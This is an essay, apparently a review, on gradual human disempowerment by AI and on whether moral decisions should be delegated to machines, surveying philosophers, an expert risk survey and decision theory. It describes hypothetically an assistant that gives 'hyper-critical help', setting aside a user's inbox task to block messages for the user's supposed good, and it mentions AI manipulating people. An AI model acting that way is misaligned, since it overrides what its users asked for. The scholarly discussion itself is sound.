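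Jedlička lists several mechanisms that could disrupt a smooth trend. Movements for and against AI may mobilise, and countries with different political systems may adopt it at different speeds. Some people will grow attached to AI systems, while others will react against pressure to use them. He proposes the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists.

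Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, so the criticism is not entirely fair. They ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and whether institutions would keep one another in check. They argue that these defences could weaken together. A strike loses its force when the employer has AI workers, and a protest loses some of its force when AI helps the police predict it. But this applies mainly late in the process. Jedlička expects conflict to begin early, when employers still need most of their workers and governments still need their soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues say little about why people would lose those early fights.

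Conflict could also end badly. Jedlička's mechanisms include lock-in, where early choices become too hard to undo, and he expects some of the worst disruption to come from society's own reaction. On his account, a single smooth decline is less likely, and the range of possible outcomes is wider and includes violent ones. A later section reviews the evidence on which handovers institutions have reversed.

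### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute how quickly the handover will happen and whether it must end in loss of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Laboratories may improve their models quickly, but companies and public bodies have to find uses for them, redesign their work, train staff and satisfy regulators. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

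Narayanan and Kapoor also separate what a system is capable of from the power people give it. A very capable system has little power if it can't spend money, change records or act without permission. Engineers can audit systems, monitor them, restrict their access and build in automatic stops, so control doesn't require a person to watch every step. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. They expect companies to want this control, since unreliable systems cost companies money.

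Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about adoption, so the rapid progress of AI models since 2025 does not refute their view. That claim would be in doubt if organisations began giving AI systems consequential powers soon after the systems became able to use them. Always-on agents may prove to be an early example, but their existence doesn't show how much authority organisations give them.

Slow adoption is also compatible with a gradual handover. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require a sudden jump in capabilities, and the transfer of authority could take forty years. Slow adoption would give people time to notice and correct mistakes, but whether they used it would depend on the supervisors Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to employ. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can oversee AI labour that is too fast, too large in scale and too complex for them to follow.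 If they are right, people might still be employed as supervisors after supervision had stopped being an effective check. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to withhold powers from systems they cannot supervise, because using such systems would be bad business.

### Would aligned AI prevent the slide?

Other critics accept that AI will become extremely capable but argue that this could help people keep control. Suppose everyone had an AI assistant that was cleverer than any human adviser and faithfully served their interests. It could warn them when a convenient arrangement would take away their influence, explain complicated laws, negotiate with other people's assistants and help millions of citizens agree on a common policy. People with such assistants would know much more about their loss of power than past populations did, and would be better equipped to stop it. On this view,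 gradual disempowerment is mainly a risk of AI that fails to serve its users.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can gradually stop serving people's interests even if each AI system follows its instructions. For example, two haulage companies might each ask a loyal AI adviser whether to replace their human dispatchers. Each adviser would correctly answer that doing so will win contracts whatever the other company does. If both companies followed the advice, their market shares would stay the same, and neither would have anyone left who could run the routes without AI. Both advisers would be perfectly aligned with their users, but neither would be responsible for the industry as a whole.

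A defender of aligned AI can answer that good advisers would see this coming and propose an agreement between the companies. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, since they themselves propose AI delegates that speak for people and better tools for collective bargaining. Their only objection is that aligning individual systems is not enough. If employers and governments have far better assistants than workers and citizens do, loyal AI could widen the gap between them.

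Krook's scenario is a reply to the same objection, because his AI is benevolent and people still lose their autonomy. The reply is less decisive than it looks, because an AI that valued human autonomy as highly as Krook does would hand some decisions back, even if the results were worse. Krook's AI doesn't, so it must give more weight to welfare than to self-government. Whether it is "well aligned" depends on whether people would endorse that weighting, which is itself a value-laden decision.

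### How 272 experts rated the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

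One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control, which may lead people to feel disempowered, lose mental abilities or become unable to shape a fulfilling life. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one, the third-highest number for any risk.

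Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The question, as MIT FutureTech gives it, was how likely each level was "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. Experts answered once on the assumption that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective measures. Without new safeguards, these five risks had the highest average severity:

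| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Mean chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Loss of human agency was not on this list, so its mean severity was at most 3.44. Assuming practical safeguards, experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or more for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for only five. Loss of agency was not one of the five, so its estimated chance was between 5 and 10 per cent. Each of the 272 experts also chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts. Loss of agency was again outside the top five, so at most 21.6 per cent chose it.

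The experts' comments described different risks. One cited gradual disempowerment and a permanent lock-in of values, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent without new safeguards and 5 per cent with them. Another feared more suicides among people who depend on chatbots for emotional support. A third named loss of agency as a top concern because people would neglect it while they could still prevent the worst outcomes. That expert feared dependence on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could simply turn off.

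The five-year window makes the ratings a poor test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, and places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Someone who agreed with Critch could still have given loss of agency a modest score for the years to 2030. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the survey's severity thresholds for security threats than for gradual social change. Other biases could have inflated the scores, since people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

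The danger was more prominent in JRC (2024), a broader foresight study in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used a Delphi survey to assess 40 risks. The study identified three as potentially existential for humanity. One was "loss of power by humans", and the other two were environmental.

The high score for power centralisation in the 2026 study may also be relevant to gradual handover. Experts thought this risk would persist despite practical safeguards, partly because the companies that develop AI are well placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues link this to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that strikes, consumer choice and voting lose force as AI replaces people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that guardrails on AI models alone may not solve the problems caused by replacing human labour, and that competition policy and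 labour protections may also be needed. The experts rated the concentration of power among people as a more severe near-term danger than the loss of human agency to machines, though handing decisions to AI could contribute to both.

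## Whether moral decisions should ever be left to machines

Gradual disempowerment would consist of many handovers, most of which look harmless on their own. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is ever acceptable for a person or institution to let a machine settle a moral question, even a single time and with no larger consequences. Defenders think machines can sometimes spare people suffering or make up for human failings. Critics think people lose something when a machine decides about someone's life, even if it decides well.

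### Relief from tragic choices

A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them whatever she does. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, calls such a choice *tragic* because obligations or values conflict and no decision can reconcile them. He takes his account of why these choices hurt partly from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts resembled conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. Someone who believes they married on a Friday will drop the belief on learning that the date was a Saturday, but someone who spends the summer in Aruba instead of New York may go on wanting New York. Similarly, the doctor who saves one patient still feels that she owed something to the other, which philosophers call a moral remainder.

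A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might deny that there is any dilemma. On this view, the doctor should save whichever patient will gain more years of healthy life, and doing so fulfills her whole duty. Danaher doesn't try to refute this. He thinks it may be enough for his argument that most people are unsure how to rank the values involved, because this leaves them wondering whether they chose rightly.

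He describes three ways of coping. People can persuade themselves that the choice isn't tragic, which spares them distress but requires them to ignore the truth. They can take responsibility and live with the result, which builds character but invites guilt and unfair blame. Or they can delegate the decision, as when two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field ask an arbitrator, but then the arbitrator has to carry the burden. That burden can be heavy, as it is for Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to.

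Today's machines feel no distress, so handing one a tragic choice removes the burden rather than passing it to someone else. But people then have to accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome, which Danaher thinks they sometimes should. He limits the claim to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take account of the moral trade-offs. He also warns against delegating so often that people lose the habit of moral thought.

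Tossing a coin would also spare everyone distress. Danaher agrees that drawing lots is a good way to choose when the claims are evenly balanced, as when three sailors are on a raft that can carry only two. But dividing a health budget among hospitals involves many considerations of unequal weight, and for that he wants a system that weighs them. In Allegheny County's model, the weights came partly from the developers. If developers understand what they are deciding, they carry the burden themselves, and if they don't, the arrangement is closer to the self-deception that Danaher wants to avoid.

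Danaher concedes that writing a trade-off into software can also make it harder to ignore. He answers that for tragic choices people might sometimes prefer an opaque system, which doesn't reveal how it balanced the values. This is hard to reconcile with his own condition that people should be confident the system takes account of the trade-offs. Officials could check its decisions in sample cases without seeing how it weighs the values, but a patient who lost out would be given no reasons that they could dispute.

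### Advice that follows the user's own principles

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose a more modest role, in which the machine advises and the person decides. They base their case on human failings. People lack information. Someone who wants to recycle a cup, for example, may not know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin will go. People also misapply their own principles, as when racist intuitions distort the judgments of committed egalitarians, and fail to act on their beliefs, sometimes for reasons as slight as low blood sugar. Governments have similar failings. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which killed more people, did not.

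The adviser would start from the user's principles. Users could enter these directly, or the software could infer them from answers to questions about particular cases. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well they fit those principles. A strict utilitarian's adviser would consider only expected consequences, while a Catholic could pick a version that Catholic experts had programmed. Each recommendation would therefore be conditional on the user's principles. A panel of experts would add a few fixed limits, such as a bar on advice about killing or stealing.

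Some of the advice would be unwelcome. A user who had entered utilitarian principles might learn that she should give most of her income to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit, because she would have to change her behaviour or admit that she doesn't hold those principles as firmly as she thought.

Using the adviser would be task delegation only if the user's principles covered every case, and they rarely do. When the humane restaurant costs more, someone who cares about both animals and saving money has to weigh the two, and if she hasn't, the software settles the trade-off for her. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the adviser might develop its users' moral views and "perhaps even" persuade them, which goes well beyond applying values the users already hold.

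*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) presents an adviser that combines several language models. A language model can discuss a moral problem far more flexibly than the software of 2017 could, but its advice may reflect leanings from its training as well as the principles its user supplied.

### When an imperfect delegate is good enough

People routinely rely on delegates whose aims differ from their own. An investor may hire an adviser who knows the market better than she does, even though she would rather not pay his fees. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when such delegation is rational. The answer depends on the delegate's *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are), its *alignment* (how closely its aims match the delegator's) and its *reach* (which decisions and options are open to it).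 The delegator is usually uncertain about all three.

One of their examples shows a trade-off between accuracy and alignment. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and averages 2. Bob knows more because he first sees one of the two values that are not in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would raise her average to about 2.33. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, with equal chances. With the bonus, he always opens it, so Alice still averages 2. With the penalty, he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5, so he leaves some good boxes shut. Overall, Alice averages about 1.92 if Bob decides, slightly less than if she decides herself.

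Access to more options can outweigh a difference in aims. In another example, Alice and Bob reason alike and want the same thing, but Bob can open two good boxes that Alice can't. Alice gets an average of 0.67 per decision if she acts alone and 1.90 if Bob acts for her, so she would gain even if he kept 1 as a fee. Having more options can also cause harm, because an AI system may be able to manipulate people in ways its principal could not, or enter high-stakes negotiations that the principal would never have faced.

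Handing over *every* decision is much more demanding. Herrmann and colleagues start from an earlier theorem for a principal and delegate with the same aims. The principal should be willing to delegate everything only if she *totally trusts* the delegate. This means that if she learns that the delegate expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that amount too. In symbols, E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t for every quantity X and threshold t, where E_π is the principal's expectation and E is the delegate's.

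They then prove a result for delegates whose aims may differ. For Alice to leave every decision to Bob, he must prefer one act to another whenever she would do so after learning exactly what he believes and wants. A single disagreement breaks this condition, because Bob could face a choice between only the two disputed acts, and he would pick the one she thinks worse.

It can be reasonable to trust someone with one decision without trusting their judgement in general. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. She will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know the price. Bob will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. Alice is sure that he is too timid, and that it will rain if he says 60 and stay dry if he says 40. She should let him decide whether to buy the ticket. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6 he will buy it only if it is going to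 rain, and at higher or lower prices he will do what she would have done anyway. But she still has reason not to trust him in general, because at a price of 0.9 he will always refuse, even when his estimate of 60 per cent would have convinced her that it was going to rain.

By the same reasoning, a county could use a model for one kind of decision and be foolish to trust it with the rest. But the mathematics assumes that the principal already has a payoff for every outcome. A county doesn't have those payoffs if it hasn't agreed how to weigh needless visits against missed children.

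### Judgment and practice

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's sentences into questions. *The Limits of Computation*, an article about his work, recounts that he was startled by how quickly people confided in ELIZA. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book of the same name, describes his distinction between *deciding*, which is computation that people can ultimately program, and *choosing*, which depends on judgment and includes factors such as emotion that no calculation covers. Weizenbaum concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions.

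In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, Joseph Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, much as they can flip coins, and that some of the results may be correct. He objects that computers reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His objection would therefore still apply if computers made more accurate decisions.

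His cases and Danaher's differ in whether a coin toss would be fair. It is fair to two patients with equal claims, since there is no further reason to favor either. But a defendant has a case to make, and a sentence that ignores it wrongs him even if a careful judge would have imposed the same one.

Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing is harder to apply to whole jobs, because most jobs involve both. In his sense, Pennsylvania's legislators were choosing when they made some investigations compulsory, while staff who apply the rule are only deciding.

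In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that moral skill comes from practice, and that people may lose it if machines make their moral decisions for them. She calls this *moral deskilling*. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) explains that, in her view, no general rule tells people what kindness or fairness requires in each situation. They have to notice what matters in it, and they get better at this with practice. Someone who loses their sense of direction by using satellite navigation may consider it a fair exchange, because map-reading is only a means of getting somewhere. Vallor thinks moral skill is also valuable in itself, so getting better at something else wouldn't make up for losing it.

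Her argument is stronger against habitual delegation than against handing over any single decision, and Danaher accepts it in that form. Practice also doesn't guarantee skill. Vallor specified that it must take place "under the right conditions", and an official who rushes through forty files a day may only learn to work faster. A later section covers measurements of how relying on automated systems affects skill.

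Landes and colleagues think the design of an adviser can reduce the danger. They distinguish deference from inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to take his word for it, but if he points at the window, she can see for herself. An adviser that only gives verdicts invites deference, and its users will be no wiser if they lose access to it. Landes and colleagues prefer a "Socratic" adviser that questions its users until they work out an answer. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) reports that other critics of artificial advisers also want them to prompt reflection.

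Answering a machine's questions takes time, though, and Giubilini and Savulescu designed their adviser for people who have little. Few shoppers want to discuss every box of eggs they buy. A workable compromise would be for shoppers to rely on the machine to identify which eggs come from hens that live outdoors, and decide for themselves how much that matters.

### Who answers for the outcome

In 1972 Weizenbaum warned in *The Limits of Computation* that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and that people therefore have no basis for challenging it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name, the *responsibility gap*, in 2004. The gap arises when an automated system causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. As Danaher summarises the argument, when an ordinary machine fails, people trace the fault to whoever designed or operated it, because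 those people controlled how it worked. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither the designer nor the operator determined. Matthias concluded that societies must either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or give up such machines.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that armies shouldn't use them because nobody is responsible for what they do, and using such weapons would violate the principles of just war.

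A European Commission report on self-driving vehicles from 2020 divides the responsibility gap into five kinds. After an accident, there may be nobody to explain publicly what happened, nobody to blame and nobody to pay compensation. Before an accident, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it and nobody who develops the habit of taking responsibility. The division is useful because the remedies differ. For example, an insurance fund can compensate a victim and still leave nobody to explain why the car didn't stop.

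Danaher reports that several philosophers deny there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues that if neither the machine nor any human is a proper target for blame, nothing is missing, and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Sven Nyholm thinks that people who supervise and direct machines can answer for them, as managers answer for their staff. Ezio Di Nucci goes further, arguing that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves.

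Danaher argues against Di Nucci that choosing an arbitrator is a different act from deciding the dispute, and that a person can do the first blamelessly whatever the arbitrator then does. He adds that people often shouldn't blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice, since it may have had no right answer. Earlier he fell back on the weaker premise that such choices seem to have no right answer, but that isn't enough for this second reply. A choice that only seems to have no right answer may have one, and somebody may deserve blame for missing it.

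Organisations may also be tempted to pass a decision through a complicated system and then point to the complexity when someone complains. Rubel and colleagues called this "agency laundering" in 2019. They cited Facebook, whose automated categories had helped advertisers aim ads at anti-Semites. The company promised changes but denied responsibility for what had already happened. Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, and insurance funds for the people it harms. But the organisation that gains from calling a choice tragic will often be the one describing it to the public.

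Anyone who looks hard enough can trace much of the responsibility in current public systems. The ACLU, for example, could trace the Allegheny model's threshold to its developers. Responsibility for a language model's leanings is harder to assign, because none of the many writers and raters who shaped them intended to advise the person now asking for help.

### What people owe to those they judge

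Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that a machine's decision would lack something owed to the person it affects, even if the machine made no mistakes and everyone knew who was accountable for it. She is concerned with people who have duties to particular others, such as a doctor to a patient or a judge to a defendant. In her view, someone who faces life in prison, or who is about to lose cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who understands what the decision means for that person's life, endorses it and feels its seriousness. She calls this *bearing the moral weight*.

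Susienka's argument rests on *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people can claim simply as human moral agents. She holds that AI can't give this respect because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability. A judge who reads out a sentence a program chose doesn't give it either, since he is only reporting a result. Using the same program for everyone would treat defendants equally, but in her view it wouldn't give any of them recognition respect.

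Susienka thinks the person who hands over the decision loses dignity too. Judges who have to impose a punishment themselves have reason to keep asking whether the law is right. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies begin to fail when citizens no longer feel "effective responsibility" for their society. Vallor worries that people who stop making decisions will become bad at it, and Susienka adds that they may also stop seeing those decisions as their responsibility.

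She overstates part of her argument when she writes that probability tells us nothing about any individual case, and that people deserve a judgment about themselves instead of a report on others like them. Doctors base a prognosis on earlier patients, and few patients would call it uninformative. She argues more convincingly that a statistical judgment leaves out most of what is particular to a person's circumstances. A parent in Allegheny County whose household gets a high score because of one child's record has good reason to want someone to look at the whole family.

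Susienka proposes a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases rather than a ban, and would let public deliberation set the limits. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge.

### Whether people meet the standard themselves

A right to a human decision ensures that the decider is capable of bearing the moral weight, but does not ensure that they will. A judge with many cases to hear may sentence someone without giving it much thought. Susienka answers that a life-changing decision ought not to leave the decider cold, and "so much the worse for us if it does". On this view, the indifferent judge fails in a duty that a program does not have. The defendant therefore has better grounds for complaint against the judge than against a program, even if the hearing was no better.

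Human judges also decide on grounds that Weizenbaum would presumably have rejected, including racial prejudice. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) notes that people often apply rules inconsistently, partly because of emotion, and that developers can program machines to apply the same rules to everyone. This consistency helps only if the rules are good, and a prejudiced program can affect every court that uses it rather than a single judge's courtroom.

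COMPAS, an American risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, shows how hard the comparison is. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The resulting dispute drew attention to the mathematical fact that a score usually can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once.

Suppose a "high-risk" label means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending and a "low-risk" label a 10 per cent chance, whichever group a person belongs to. In a group of 100 people of whom 40 will reoffend, the score must then label 60 as high-risk, including 24 of the 60 who will not reoffend. In a group of 100 of whom 20 will reoffend, it must label 20 as high-risk, including 8 of the 80 who will not. The labels mean the same thing in both groups, but among people who will not reoffend, the score wrongly labels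 40 per cent as high-risk in the first group and 10 per cent in the second. Equalising those shares would make the labels mean different things for different groups.

Human judges who estimate risk make the same trade-off, usually without knowing it and without leaving figures that anyone could check. Defenders of algorithms, whose case Danaher describes, therefore see an advantage in software, because it forces people to state the trade-off. This advantage exists only if the owner lets outsiders examine the system, and COMPAS is proprietary.

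People's record in making important decisions weakens the claim that those decisions are safer with them. It does less to weaken the claim that people owe one another a human decision, because failing to meet an obligation doesn't cancel it. But repeated failure matters to the person being judged, who might reasonably choose a fair program over a careless judge.

### Whether a correct answer is enough

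Danaher and Susienka agree that deciding someone's fate weighs on a decent person. Danaher thinks people should sometimes be spared this burden, while Susienka thinks the person whose fate is being decided is owed a decision-maker who feels it. When a doctor chooses who gets a ventilator, the doctor's distress won't help the patient who goes without, which supports Danaher's view. But that patient's family might mind very much if they learned that the choice had troubled nobody.

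Their arguments are strongest in different cases. An official who divides a budget among thousands of patients will never meet most of them and has no personal relationship with them for a machine to damage, whereas a judge meets the defendant in person. The ventilator case has features of both, since the doctor is rationing scarce equipment but also has duties to each patient.

Herrmann and colleagues' method could partly account for dignity. If Alice dislikes having machines make certain decisions, she can subtract something from the value of delegating them. But the method includes only what matters to the principal. In Allegheny County the principal is the county, while the parent has the strongest claim to a human decision. The county could therefore be rational to delegate and still wrong the parent.

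It is also misleading to speak of a correct answer when reasonable people weigh the outcomes differently. The people who lose will want to know whose weighing prevailed and how they can contest it. An official can give reasons, and voters can press for a change in a published rule. An opaque system of the kind Danaher sometimes favours provides neither reasons nor a published rule, so a public body would find it hard to defend. Such a system is easier to accept for a private dilemma that affects only the person using it, because the only person who could demand reasons has chosen to do without them.

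## Where carrying out a task ends and judging values begins

Danaher would let machines settle some moral questions and Susienka would keep many of them for people, but either policy requires a way to recognise a moral question. Weizenbaum's line, roughly that machines should calculate and people should judge, is not enough because a calculation can already contain a judgment. Acting on an uncertain forecast of danger, for example, requires deciding which mistakes are worse, even though the forecast looks purely factual.

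### How the cost of mistakes sets the threshold

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot keep moral judgments out of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, an inspector should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

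The same reasoning gives a rule for a child-protection office. Let p be the chance that a child is at risk, c the cost of a needless visit and m the cost of a missed child. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a visit to a child at risk prevents the harm and that leaving a safe family alone costs nothing. A visit is then a mistake only if the child was safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c. Closing the call is a mistake only if the child was at risk, so its expected cost is p × m. The office should visit if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

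p > c / (c + m)

Suppose Allegheny County receives 1,000 reports and has a perfectly calibrated model, so that, for example, 30 per cent of the children who score 0.3 are at risk. The model gives 700 reports a score of 0.1, 200 a score of 0.3 and 100 a score of 0.6. In total, 190 children are at risk, with 70 in the lowest-scoring group and 60 in each of the others.

If the county considers a missed child four times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Staff make 300 visits, 180 of them needless, and miss 70 children. If the county considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Staff then make 100 visits, 40 of them needless, and miss 130 children.

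Both policies use the same model and the same facts. The lower threshold finds 60 more children but leads to 140 more needless visits, and the records don't show whether that trade-off is good. Whoever sets the threshold makes the moral choice, even if they think of it as a technical setting. A developer who picks 0.5 because it looks neutral has treated a missed child as no worse than a needless visit.

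The county doesn't need an exact figure for either cost. With these scores, every possible weighing leads to one of four policies:

| How bad a missed child is, compared with a needless visit | Visits | Needless visits | Children missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two-thirds as bad | 0 | 0 | 190 |
| Two-thirds to 2⅓ times as bad | 100 | 40 | 130 |
| 2⅓ to 9 times as bad | 300 | 180 | 70 |
| More than 9 times as bad | 1,000 | 810 | 0 |

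If one official set the ratio at four and another set it at eight, they would therefore agree on every visit, but if they set it at two and three, they would disagree about 200 families.

The rule also applies to an AI assistant that a user has told to "sort out my inbox". To archive a message unread, the assistant has to treat the chance that the message matters as small enough to ignore. If missing an important message is 49 times as bad as having to glance at a useless one, the assistant should show the user anything with more than a 2 per cent chance of being important. Few users have thought about that figure, so they get whatever trade-off the developers and the training data happened to produce.

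### Whether a machine can supply only the probability

An obvious remedy is to have the machine report the probability p and let people set the threshold. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted scientists to work this way, estimating probabilities and leaving the decisions to others. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability also accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. That objection is not very convincing, because the scientist could present the figure as a rough estimate and state its uncertainty.

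Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that researchers make value choices before there is any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for cancer. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the growths and resorted to majority votes.

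A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, which can lead regulators to relax the limits, as Maine did after the 1990 count. Treating every doubtful growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, which can lead to stricter limits that may burden industry for no benefit. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have fully solved the problem, because the higher doses left other visible damage in the liver that could identify the treated rats. A regulator who sees only the final count cannot weigh the two errors differently from the pathologist.

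Allegheny County's officials are in a similar position, because the developers' choices influenced every score before anyone set a threshold. When people set the threshold, they therefore do an important part of the weighing of values, but not all of it.

Douglas does not think values can replace evidence. Wanting something to be true is still a bad reason to believe it. The county's fear of missing a child is a good reason to lower the threshold, but it doesn't make any particular child more likely to be in danger.

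### Open and closed delegation

The argument from error costs shows that someone has to weigh the mistakes, but not whether that is the principal or the delegate. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) address this more directly in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, which restates a theory of delegation they published in 1998. They distinguish two extremes. In *closed* delegation, the principal specifies the task completely and expects the delegate only to carry out the steps. In *open* delegation, the principal specifies an abstract task or a result, and the delegate works out how to achieve it.

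A principal can also leave open whether to act at all. "Visit if the family needs it" leaves the delegate to decide whether the family needs a visit, while "visit if the score is above 0.2" is closed. Pennsylvania's duty to investigate severe neglect is nearly closed, but someone still has to decide how bad neglect must be to count as severe. "Sort out my inbox" is open in almost every respect, since the user hasn't described the steps or what a sorted inbox would look like.

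Falcone and Castelfranchi also grade how far a delegate departs from its instructions in order to be helpful. An assistant that gives *literal help* does exactly what the user asked, such as moving newsletters to a folder. With *overhelp*, it does more, perhaps drafting replies as well. With *critical help*, it gets the result another way, such as by cancelling the newsletters. With *hyper-critical help*, it drops the task to serve an interest the user overlooked. It might leave the inbox alone and block all messages until Monday because the user needs a rest. Williamson's robots give everyone hyper-critical help by not letting people drive.

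On this theory, some openness is unavoidable because even a delegate with detailed instructions has to monitor and adjust its own actions. Openness is also useful because the principal often doesn't know the local circumstances. But Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that a more intelligent delegate is less likely to do exactly what the principal expected.

Openness is an imperfect sign of value delegation. Someone who asks an assistant for the fastest train to Edinburgh leaves the search method entirely open but hands over no value judgment, because nobody disputes what "fastest" means. Closed delegation can also hand over value judgments. A county that installs a finished model gets a completely specified procedure, but the developers specified it, so it reflects the county's own values only if officials understood and accepted its trade-offs.

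### What an instruction leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's instructions to a contract to explain why people can't write instructions that leave no gaps. A complete contract would specify what to do in every possible situation, but people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some of the relevant facts. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 has gaps. Neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

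A robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room will knock over a vase in its way. A human porter paid the same way walks around the vase, even though the contract doesn't cover vases. Law and custom add *implied terms* to the contract, and the porter knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to consult such outside norms too. They don't think developers can build the norms in once and for all, because the right answer depends on the situation. For example, nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, unless perhaps the patients considered the vase sacred.

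Their account suggests that a delegate is still carrying out the task when it fills a gap in its instructions in a way that practically everyone affected would accept, and begins to judge values when accepted norms conflict or don't cover the case. An assistant needs no instruction to keep a tax office letter or to avoid forwarding medical results to a colleague. But no custom settles whether a user with half an hour to spare should write to a lonely uncle or an impatient client. In Allegheny County, the law settles what to do about severe neglect. For milder neglect, neither law nor custom settles how many needless visits are worth making to find one neglected child.

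When a contract doesn't settle a question, someone needs the authority to decide it. For business partners, economists would give control to the one whose decisions outside the contract do most to increase their joint profit. This is a poor guide for the county, because the families it visits are not partners and have no share in any profit.

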